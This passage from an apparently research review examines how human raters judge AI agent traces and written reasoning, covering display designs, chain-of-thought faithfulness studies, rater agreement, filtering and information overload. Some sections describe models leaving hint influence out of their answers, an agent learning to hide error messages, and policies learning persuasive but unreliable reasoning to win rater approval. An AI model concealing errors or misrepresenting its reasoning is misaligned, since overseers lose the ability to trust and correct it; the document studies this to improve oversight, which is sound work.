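Participants' confidence did change. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the original trace and 4.8 with the new interface. That comparison is based on 11 verdicts per display, and its 95% interval only just excludes no effect. When participants found an error, they also took less time with the new interface, an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the original trace, but the interval for that comparison includes no difference.

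Participants in the third study could use the web freely, and many of them did the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. It also makes the 46% more striking, because a rater with only the trace would have had less information. However, the researchers chose tasks that raters could not judge from any single screenshot, and asked for an answer within about five minutes.

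The three studies provide evidence about how to display a trace and how many errors people miss with one. They don't show how much a trace helps, because none of them had a group that saw only the final answer. Other designs filter the trace, as in *HANSEL* (2026), or redraw it, as in *From Watching to Steering* (2026).

### Why a reasonable process persuades

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, their most common stated reason was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the result was correct.

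This inference is weak because failed runs often have reasonable outlines too. Suppose 90% of successful runs and 80% of failed runs have a reasonable outline, and half of all runs succeed. Learning that a run has a reasonable outline then raises the chance that it succeeded from 50% to only 53%. (These numbers are invented, but the increase is small whenever the first two percentages are close.) A rater who treats the outline as strong evidence will accept many failures.

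An outline helps when the plan is wrong. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. An outline helps much less when the agent planned the right step but did it badly. A flowchart box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

Zhao and colleagues' coding runs suggest why a failed trace can look orderly. The most common cause of failure, at 31%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the computer, and the agent's later reasoning tended to be consistent with it. In one run, the agent had to create a shared folder in a particular place. When it received a message that the program `sudo` was missing, it assumed that it lacked permission, so it built the folder somewhere else, set the access rules and carefully checked them. Everything after that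 assumption looks like competent work, but the final check confirms only that the folder's settings are correct, not that it is in the required place.

Participants also felt reassured just because evidence was there. They tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. The specification display ticked requirements based on the agent's trace, so it also ticked any that the agent had wrongly recorded as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence in the third study.

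A trace also doesn't show what the agent never did. Several participants worried that the agent had missed better sources, and one remarked that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. Raters would need to do their own searches to check that.

### How far people agree about a whole trace

People mostly agree on whether a run succeeded, even if they often misjudge traces. Hu and colleagues had graduate students in AI read the full actions and screenshots of computer-use runs and mark each item on a list of requirements as pass or fail. For three of the agents, a second rater independently labelled a 30% sample.

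The two raters agreed on whether a run had fully succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent. Most of these runs failed, so raters could have agreed often just by marking every run a failure. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.77 and 0.88, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for the most capable of the three agents, perhaps because near-successes are harder to judge than obvious failures.

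Two raters can overlook the same thing, so high agreement doesn't mean that their verdicts are right. The list of requirements probably also explains much of the agreement. Raters knew from it what to look for, while the aquarium users had to work that out themselves.

Raters agree far less on where a run went wrong. In LongRCA Bench, 22 computer science students read failed runs averaging 156 steps and typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each. They knew the run had failed and had AI-written summaries to help them navigate. They had to find the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that nobody later repaired, and to name the role responsible, such as the planner or the agent that books accommodation.

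Zhang and colleagues had labels from two or three raters for 294 of the runs, which gave 310 pairs to compare. The raters in a pair chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. Allowing a difference of up to five steps raised agreement only to 50.3%, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. In an earlier practice round, only 24.7% of pairs chose the same step.

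The raters seem to have had different explanations of the failure. The gaps are too wide to come mainly from miscounting or trouble choosing between neighbouring steps. Two raters chose the same step 59% of the time when they blamed the same role, but only 4% of the time when they blamed different roles. In the travel example, one rater might blame the step that recorded the wrong price, and another the check that should have caught it. The first choice fits the rules better, but applying them requires judging what would have happened otherwise.

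Some studies report much better agreement on steps. Zhao and colleagues had two people label each failed run and obtained kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 on their main labels, but both people started from the same AI-written draft. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three raters, who also had AI suggestions, chose the critical step with a kappa of 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.67 on a second set with longer runs and more code. The second figure covers only runs where at least two of the three raters agreed. Shorter runs are probably easier to label, but sharing an AI draft or suggestions can also produce agreement that raters would not have reached independently.

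### Labels on steps and labels on runs

A label on a whole run is fairly reliable when raters have clear requirements, but it contains little information. A single "failed" label covers 156 steps, most of them harmless, so many such labels are needed to determine which steps training should discourage.

A label on the step that caused the failure would be much more informative if it were right. The agreement figures put a rough upper limit on how often raters choose the right step. Suppose each failure was caused by one step and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters who are each right with probability $p$ then both choose the correct step with probability $p^2$. Since they agree only 40.3% of the time, $p$ can be at most $\sqrt{0.403}$, or about 63%. If raters sometimes choose the same wrong step, $p$ is lower. Adding raters won't help identify the step if a failure has no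 single cause.

Wrong labels do more harm if they are biased in one direction. In Hu and colleagues' data, the median error became visible 17 steps after the agent made it, so a hurried rater may blame the step where the trouble appears. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, an agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, and the command failed without a message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when a correct command to save the work returned an error. A policy penalised for that command would learn to avoid the step that exposed the failure, much as the agent in the software example learns to hide its error messages.

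Raters label steps more consistently when they don't have to explain the whole run. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three raters judged whether each action served the user's task and, if not, which of three kinds of deviation it was. They reached a kappa of 0.84 over 2,264 actions, after another rater had removed uninformative steps such as waiting. *ATBench* (2026) shows a similar contrast for unsafe runs. Three raters matched the final labels 80% to 88% of the time on what harm resulted, but only 60% to 72% on how the agent had failed.

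Raters can still miss errors when they label steps locally. Opening the 2023 tax return looks reasonable when the agent is on the right website, so a rater who doesn't notice the 2024 return would approve it. Developers also have to decide what counts as one step. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes this as unsettled for agents that call tools and delegate work to other agents.

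For training, then, it is safer to have raters judge the whole run against written requirements, and label single steps only on questions they can answer from the step and its immediate context. Labels for the cause of a failure are still useful to an engineer looking for a bug, who can test each suggestion. Training a reward model includes no such test, so a developer who wants to use these labels for training should at least collect several independent ones per run and keep the disagreements, instead of treating one rater's choice of step as the correct answer.

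## Showing raters the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and many agents do so before each action. This text, also called a chain of thought, often appears in a trace beside the tool calls and command output. Those are recorded automatically, but the reasoning, like an agent's plans and summaries, is the model's own account, so it can omit or misstate what produced the answer.

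### What the reasoning leaves out

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked again after adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B was an option the model hadn't chosen. If the model switched to B, the hint had probably changed its answer, and they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

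*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of these cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 33%. Neither mentioned it in 12%. A rater who reads only the answer would usually see no sign of the hint, but reading the reasoning as well would usually reveal it.

The 88% comes from keyword matching, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it, so the figure is not a general measure of honesty. *Lie to Me* (2026) found wide variation between model families. There is also disagreement about what it means when a model doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the reasoning can still be faithful, but *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint biases the reasoning slightly at many points,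 in which case no single sentence would look wrong.

### The case for and against showing it

A model's written reasoning can reveal assumptions that a log doesn't. In the Lisbon booking, the log would record that the agent selected a fare called "Flex". The reasoning might show that the agent assumed "Flex" fares allow changes, so the rater would know what to look up. If the agent wrote that it had read the fare conditions, the rater could check the log for a visit to that page.

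Reasoning can also contradict the answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people AI answers to obscure factual questions. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself like this, people agreed with the answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. (Only three of the twelve wrong answers had contradictions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.)

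The case against showing raters the model's reasoning is that fluent reasoning persuades people whether or not it is right, as a sensible-looking sequence of actions does. Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

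With explanations, people accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, and their overall accuracy rose slightly. That result therefore isn't evidence that explanations make people worse judges.

### Willingness to accept and ability to discriminate

Suppose a rater judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, at first without any reasoning. The table shows two ways the rater's verdicts could change when the reasoning appears. (The numbers are invented.)

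| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| More willing to accept | 74 | 56 | 118 |
| Less able to discriminate | 55 | 45 | 110 |

The more willing rater needs less convincing to accept an answer, but distinguishes right from wrong about as well as before. The less able rater still accepts 100 answers, but more of them are wrong. If a study reported only the false positive rate, the more willing rater would look worse, at 56% against 45%, although the less able rater is the one whose judgement deteriorated.

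Signal detection theory separates the two changes. It assumes that each answer strikes the rater as more or less convincing, that right answers are more convincing on average, and that the rater accepts everything above some threshold. If $H$ is the share of right answers accepted and $F$ the share of wrong answers accepted, then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $Z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first quantity, $d'$, measures discrimination. The second, $c$, measures how strict the threshold is. In the table, $d'$ is about 0.5 for both the original and the more willing rater, but 0.25 for the less able one. The more willing rater's threshold falls from 0 to −0.4.

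In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures in an experiment where 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Compared with people who had no AI help, those who saw an AI recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty had one 0.34 lower, so both groups needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. The type of help had no significant effect on discrimination.

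The effect of a lower threshold depends on how often the AI is right. If 90% of answers are right, the more willing rater in the table gives 71% correct verdicts, compared with 60% without reasoning. If only 10% are right, the same rater gives 47% correct verdicts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that accepting an AI's advice more readily helps people when the AI is much more accurate than they are, and hurts when it is less accurate.

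### A study with a no-reasoning condition

To find out whether reasoning makes raters worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, a study needs a group that sees no reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included such a group. The study gave high school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Participants had studied the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems, so they had to rely on whatever accompanied the answer.

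Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with one addition: the full reasoning, an AI-written summary of it, a separately written argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. The summaries resemble what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users in place of the full reasoning.

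False trust here means the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong, which is different from the false positive rate.

| What participants saw | Judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
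| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusions that reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. By the formula above, $d'$ was 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.57 with the full reasoning and 0.54 with arguments on both sides. Full reasoning and two-sided arguments differed mainly in threshold, as people who saw both sides were about as strict as those who saw only the answer.

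The apparent benefit of full reasoning is also uncertain, because each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. The gap between the two rates widened by 15 points, but the standard error was about 10 points even before allowing for repeated judgements by the same people. The safest reading is that the study found no sign that full reasoning harmed discrimination, and weak evidence that it helped.

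The benefit may also depend on skill. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and 59% with the full reasoning. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 64% with the full reasoning. Participants sorted themselves into these groups, and few are likely to have known the answers, so these results only justify repeating the test with expert raters.

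Participants were poor judges of whether the reasoning helped them. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and were right more often overall (67% against 56%). Asking raters whether reasoning helped them would therefore partly measure whether it had convinced them.

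### Which flaws people notice

Reading a model's reasoning helps raters find errors only if they notice the flaws in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people recruited online. Each person saw one picture with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour shown was morally acceptable, and its verdict. The researchers planted one error in some of the explanations and none in the others, then asked each person whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

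| Planted error | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Omission of a necessary step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Participants missed omissions more often than any other type of error. An omission leaves no incorrect text for a reader to notice, and some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models.

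Skimming doesn't seem to explain the result. Park and colleagues report that detection rates stayed stable when they excluded fast responses, although they give no separate figures. Their quality check removed responses that took under 60 seconds, and the median response took 6.8 minutes. Excluding people who barely read the page doesn't show what careful readers would catch with more time.

People reported errors more often when the verdict disagreed with the benchmark's label than when it matched. Reports rose by 17 to 27 points for flawed reasoning and by 23 points for clean reasoning, so people seem to have become more suspicious of everything rather than better at finding flaws.

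The same caution applies to the results on tone. Participants reported errors in 50% of cases when the reasoning was hedged and 41% when it was confident. These rates appear to include reasoning without errors, because they average 46%, close to the 48% average across all four rows of the table and well below the 58% average for the three kinds of error. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report an error, without making them worse at recognising one.

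The study shows that people who read the reasoning miss many of its flaws. It can't show whether reasoning helps or harms, because none of these participants judged a verdict without it.

### The formats people prefer

If people miss flaws in ordinary reasoning, a clearer layout might help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting reasoning with 50 students, using arithmetic, factual and logic problems. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, then planted errors in some of the reasoning. Students had to identify the faulty step or report no error.

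| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Found the faulty step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

The two remaining formats were a direct answer and a majority vote over several attempts, which 6% and none of the students preferred.

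Students were much better at finding the faulty step with plain text than with the plan, the format they liked most, but barely better than with the series of smaller questions. They noticed that something was wrong about equally often in all six formats, flagging between 92% and 96% of the flawed examples. False alarms differed by only two or three trials, too few to rank the formats.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, seem to find the opposite. They gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive displays with colour-coded quantities. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and 81% to 86% with the interactive displays. However, nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong, so anyone who rejected everything would have scored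 90%. The displays could therefore have raised scores by making people more suspicious. But people also found the faulty step more often, 85% of the time with a diagram compared with 66% with plain text, and suspicion alone wouldn't help them do that.

Zhou and colleagues showed raters the same solution in different on-screen formats, while Lim and colleagues prompted the model differently for each format, so the text itself changed. A better display of the same reasoning may help raters even if asking the model for more structured reasoning does not.

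Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also changed the text, using self-contained steps that made the reasoning about three times as long. The analysis covered 80 people, each of whom saw either this format or ordinary reasoning. People rated the new format as more useful and easier to use, but those who saw it judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary reasoning. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Developers should therefore choose formats by how accurately raters judge answers of known quality, including enough correct answers to show whether raters wrongly reject them.

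### Consequences for training labels

A rater who becomes more willing to accept answers affects training differently from one who becomes worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the invented example, a reward model trained on accept-or-reject verdicts given without reasoning scores right answers 0.20 higher than wrong ones on average. With reasoning, the gap falls only to 0.18 for the more willing rater, but to 0.10 for the less able one. When raters compare two answers that both come with reasoning, a general increase in willingness should largely cancel out. But it inflates developers' estimates of how often a model is right if they base those estimates on accept-or-reject verdicts.

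This holds only if reasoning makes every answer more acceptable by about the same amount. If some reasoning is more persuasive in ways unrelated to correctness, raters will favour it, and a policy trained on their comparisons can learn to write it.

Some ways of using reasoning don't lower the threshold. Presenting arguments on both sides didn't lower it in Palod and colleagues' study. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without seeing a recommendation kept a threshold close to that of people with no AI help. They took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation. The equivalent for raters would be a list of the model's assumptions to check, with its conclusion withheld until they have checked them.

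## Information overload and ways of selecting what raters see

Lang and colleagues' model leaves out the time and attention it takes to read a trace. Raters given more information sometimes judge no better, or even worse. Developers can shorten the trace or lay it out more clearly, but shortening it may remove a line the raters needed.

### How little of a trace matters

*HANSEL* describes a system that picks out the important pages from a web agent's trace. Before building it, two researchers read 96 runs in full and marked each step a person would need to see to verify the final answer, such as setting a filter or opening the page with a price on it. Runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which they marked only 3.1. The rest were mostly page loads, scrolling, failed clicks and searches the agent abandoned.

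Those runs were short compared with the 1,243 failed runs collected in *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents searched the web to answer hard questions. The *SearchAuditor* runs averaged 65,100 tokens, with a median of 39,400. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a person reading 240 words a minute would need more than three hours for the average run and about two hours for the median one. Roughly three quarters of the text came from the agents' tools, mainly as search results and web pages.

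Raters can't rely on reading only the beginning or end of a trace. The decisive error came a median of 58% of the way through, and 46% of these errors fell in the final third. Agents then made another 17 tool calls on average. In a quarter of the runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in the material the agent had retrieved. A rater reading the full trace would have come across it, but nothing would have distinguished it from the surrounding text.

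If the evidence of an error appears in one place and a rater skims the trace, reading a random 40% of it, they have a 40% chance of seeing the evidence. If it appears in three separate places, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%. (In the earlier numerical illustration, hiding failures was the better strategy until raters noticed about 79% of them.) Raters don't skim at random, and a good one knows where to look, but they also have to recognise the error when they reach it.

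### More information and more confidence

In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to an investment research group, the psychologist Paul Slovic described an experiment on the effects of extra information. He studied eight expert handicappers, who predict horse races from statistics. Each expert chose the five statistics they would most want from a list of 88, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. They then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, once with each amount of information, and stated how confident they were. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reprints Slovic's account.

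On average, the experts were as accurate with five statistics as with 40. Three of them got worse with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. They also became less consistent. The more statistics they had, the more their rankings changed when they judged a race a second time.

Eight people is a small sample. Each expert received the statistics in increasing amounts, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same race again. The experts had also chosen which statistics to see first, so the later ones were those they thought mattered least. This makes the flat accuracy less surprising, but the rise in confidence is still hard to justify.

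*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports the same mismatch in three later studies, in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. The participants in one study were college football experts who predicted the results of games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their own limited ability to use the information they are given.

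True information can also lower accuracy. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew the names of the teams, but believed the names helped them. A plausible reason is that they relied on old loyalties and impressions of the teams instead of better evidence.

In a 1986 experiment, however, people who estimated quantities and gave a range for each one became less overconfident as they received more information. Their predictions improved and their ranges widened. Having to state a range may have made them think about how wrong they could be, which a rater who only clicks "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't have to do.

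These experiments differ from judging a trace because the handicappers had to combine many weak clues, none of which could settle who would win a race. A trace may contain one screenshot that settles the question, and a rater who finds it can ignore everything else. The full Lisbon trace is therefore more useful than 35 extra statistics about a horse, provided that the rater finds the error page. A rater who misses it is in much the same position as the handicappers, with a lot of weakly reassuring material and growing confidence that they have been thorough.

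The loss of consistency harms training less than the false confidence does, because random errors tend to cancel out. False confidence can do more lasting harm if developers give extra weight to labels that raters feel sure about, or let raters stop reading once they feel sure.

### Irrelevant detail

Irrelevant material takes time to read and may also weaken the effect of evidence the rater has already found. Psychologists call this weakening the dilution effect. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported it in 1981 in experiments where people predicted how someone would behave. According to Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, knowing a person's category helped predict their behaviour, but participants relied on the category less when they also received details with no predictive value.

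The effect is a mistake by the usual rules of probability. Let $L$ be how many times likelier an item is to appear in a failed run than in a successful one. A rater who starts with some odds of failure should multiply them by the $L$ of each independent item:

$$\text{odds of failure} = \text{starting odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3 \times \cdots$$

An irrelevant item is equally likely in failed and successful runs, so its likelihood ratio $L$ is 1 and it doesn't change the probability that the run failed. Suppose half of all runs fail and a rater sees an error page with $L = 9$. The probability that this run failed is then 90%, and it stays at 90% however many irrelevant screenshots follow.

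If the rater averages the items instead of multiplying them, the error page and three irrelevant screenshots give a geometric mean of $9^{1/4}$, or about 1.7, and the rater puts the chance of failure at 63%. With eleven irrelevant screenshots, which make the run about as long as the average one in *HANSEL*, that chance falls to 55%. (These numbers are invented, and few people would average so completely.) A rater who makes this mistake gives the failed run close to even odds of success without having overlooked anything.

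Researchers have repeatedly found dilution, but they disagree about its cause. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that it comes partly from a rule of ordinary conversation, which is that people normally mention things because they are relevant. A participant who receives a useless detail from an experimenter therefore reasonably assumes it matters. In the paper's experiment, useless details about a product weakened the effect of useful ones.

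If conversational norms are the main cause of dilution, raters might be less prone to it when they read a raw log, because nobody chose its contents for them, than when they read an agent's report or a display labelled "key evidence". Telling raters plainly that most of a trace is irrelevant should also help.

Peters and Rothbart instead argue that a useless detail matters because it makes the person seem a better or worse example of the category. Atypical details weaken a prediction, but typical ones can leave it unchanged or even strengthen it. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* also disputes the idea that people simply dilute good evidence. That study used simple perceptual stimuli and asked people to state how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one option, so individual judgements can be examined as well as their order.

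Peters and Rothbart's version is more worrying for raters than simple dilution. Irrelevant steps in an agent's trace are often typical of good work, such as opening the right site, reading several pages and checking a total. If such steps make a run look successful, they would push raters towards accepting it rather than just make them less sure. That would fit the Microsoft studies, in which participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed sensible. However, no experiment cited here has tested dilution with agent traces, so the size of the effect on raters is unknown.

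### Shorter and clearer traces

If the trace is too long, developers can show raters a selection from it or arrange the whole trace so that the important parts are easier to find. *HANSEL* tests selection. The system gives GPT-5.4 the user's request, the agent's final answer and the full trace, and the model picks the pages that the answer depends on. The user then sees those pages as live websites, with the agent's filters and searches still applied and the relevant parts highlighted in red. In one example, the agent should have looked for flats in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. A user can see the wrong location on the page, correct it and get the right answer.

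The researchers tested this with 14 participants, who each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary display of the answer and its source links. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. In both conditions, participants could open the step-by-step trace and search the web. They had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, so noticing an error wasn't enough.

| | HANSEL | Ordinary display |
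|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions when the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Correct submissions when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Average time for correct submissions | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The time saving is fairly solid, since it also appears when incorrect submissions are included. The difference in accuracy (82% against 75% overall) comes from four submissions and could easily be due to chance. Participants' confidence still rose sharply. The researchers noticed that some participants checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions but not whether those actions were right.

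Participants were therefore more confident when they had less to read, whereas the handicappers were more confident when they had more. Perhaps confidence in both cases depends on how good the evidence looks. A thick file seems thorough, and a few highlighted pages seem focused. Whatever the reason, developers can't use raters' confidence to decide how much to show them.

The display also changed how participants worked. In 10 of the 42 correct submissions made with the ordinary display, the participant started by going straight to a web browser to do the task independently. None of the 46 correct submissions made with HANSEL started this way, and in half of them the participant never left the interface. Redoing the task is slow, but a rater who does so is more likely to find a better option that the agent never looked at than one who stays within the agent's own pages.

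*From Watching to Steering* tests changing the layout instead. Its system, VibeTrace, turns a coding agent's log into a flowchart with one node per action. Actions that took longer have larger nodes, failed actions are red, and clicking a node opens the matching part of the log, which is kept in full.

Twenty people who had used coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with VibeTrace and five with the plain log. Each question was about a different trace and asked what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. The researchers balanced which traces appeared in which format. With VibeTrace, participants answered 95% of questions correctly and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

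These are large gains, but the task was easier than a rater's. A rater starts without knowing whether anything is wrong, whereas a question about the cause of an error reveals that there is one, and multiple-choice options narrow the search further. Red nodes mark only the failures that the software detects, such as a command that returns an error, so every node would look normal if an agent opened the wrong year's tax return.

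In the same study, a user saw three red nodes in the flowchart of a long run and opened each of them. The first marked a temporary limit on web searches, which had done no harm. The other two marked problems that had prevented the agent from saving its work. To understand why, the user skipped the intermediate steps and read the summary at the end of the run. The flowchart had quickly shown him where the problems were, but for the explanation he relied on the kind of summary that other agents have got wrong.

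Together, the two studies are good evidence that selection and layout save time. VibeTrace also shows that people answer specific questions about a trace more accurately when it is well laid out. Neither study shows that raters accept fewer wrong outputs, and the Microsoft researchers found no such improvement with their redesigned display.

### AI reviewers given the whole record

A direct test of selection would give some raters the full trace, some a selection from it and some no trace. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, using AI reviewers instead of people. A diff is a list of the lines that a programmer or agent changed, and code reviewers normally start from it. The researchers had coding agents complete 113 programming tasks in each of three set-ups, producing 339 pieces of work. An AI model then compared each piece with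 a reference solution and listed its problems, 882 in total.

The reviewers, all based on GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't see these lists. They all had the diff and the rest of the code, but what else they received and how they used it varied by condition. The score is the share of the listed problems they found, averaged over six combinations of coding agent and review software.

| What the reviewer had besides the code | Problems found |
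|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| Full trace | 25.9% |
| Only the user's and the agent's messages | 29.0% |
| Full trace, from which the reviewer first selected useful evidence | 27.8% |
| Full trace, which the reviewer first turned into questions linked to evidence | 30.4% |
| Full trace, consulted only after inspecting the code | 27.1% |

The full trace raised the average by less than three points and helped in only four of the six combinations. Reviewers given the full trace opened only about 10% of its text. The selected or organised versions raised the average more, by 4 to 7 points over the diff alone.

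The first row isn't a fair baseline, because reviewers without a trace also didn't receive the task description. Some of the other reviewers' gains may have come from knowing what the user had asked for. The remaining rows don't have this problem, because every reviewer could read the request. The most telling result among them is that reviewers who saw only the messages found more problems than those who saw the full trace, which contains the same messages plus the commands and their output. The additional information, though true, seems to have made problems harder for these reviewers to find.

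The top score is harder to interpret. Reviewers who wrote questions first could also run up to ten targeted checks and hand work to other agents, and they processed three to six times as much text as reviewers who had only the diff. They may have scored higher simply because they did more work. They didn't comment much more often. In one combination they made 394 comments, compared with 376 from reviewers who had only the diff. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many comments were wrong, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more useful review.

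One of their examples shows what a trace can add to a finished product. An agent was extending a library that converts data from one form to another, and it wrote that its new code would still respect users' custom conversion rules. Because of this claim, a reviewer tested the new code with a custom rule and found that the code ignored it.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to people. Given the 10% figure, raters with a long trace will very likely leave most of it unread too, since people read far more slowly than a model and get tired. Developers could try the designs from the other results with raters, but they can't tell from those results how much raters would benefit. For example, an agent's messages may persuade people more easily than they persuaded these reviewers, in which case the messages-only version could make raters' judgments worse. A rater would also probably need someone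 else to turn a trace into eight questions, which an AI reviewer can do in a few minutes.

### What a filter leaves out

A person or a program has to decide what goes into a shorter trace. Liang and colleagues needed to find the decisive error in each of their failed runs. They thought it would be too slow for people to read every run without guidance, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 read each one first and suggest a few places where the error might be. A member of the research team then checked the suggestions against the trace and could move, correct or reject them.

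Only one person labelled each run, so the results can't show how often people would have chosen a different step without the suggestions. The model also had the correct answer to compare with the agent's, which a filter for ordinary rating work usually wouldn't have, since raters are needed when the correct answer isn't already known.

Models find it much harder to locate the decisive error without the correct answer. Liang and colleagues' best system, running on GPT-5.5, identified the exact step in 45% of the failed runs and a step within the acceptable range in 59%, even with the information that every run had failed. A rater who saw only the part of the trace around the suspected step would miss the decisive error in about four failed runs out of ten. A filter that marked several places would miss fewer errors but give the rater more to read.

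*HANSEL*'s filter has an easier job, because it only has to find the pages that the answer relied on. It found 86% of the 211 pages that the researchers had marked. But 16% of the passages it highlighted were irrelevant or weren't visible on the page, sometimes because the model had treated its own reasoning as the page's content.

Whether a filter helps depends on what it loses and how much attention it saves. If it keeps the decisive page with probability $r$, and a rater who sees the shorter version notices the problem with probability $s$, then the rater notices it overall with probability

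$$q = r \times s$$

With $r = 0.86$ and $s = 0.9$, $q$ is about 77%. This is a big improvement for a rater who would catch the problem only half the time in the full trace, but a loss for one who would catch it 85% of the time. The best raters therefore gain least from a filter, and no rater using one can catch the problem at a rate higher than $r$.

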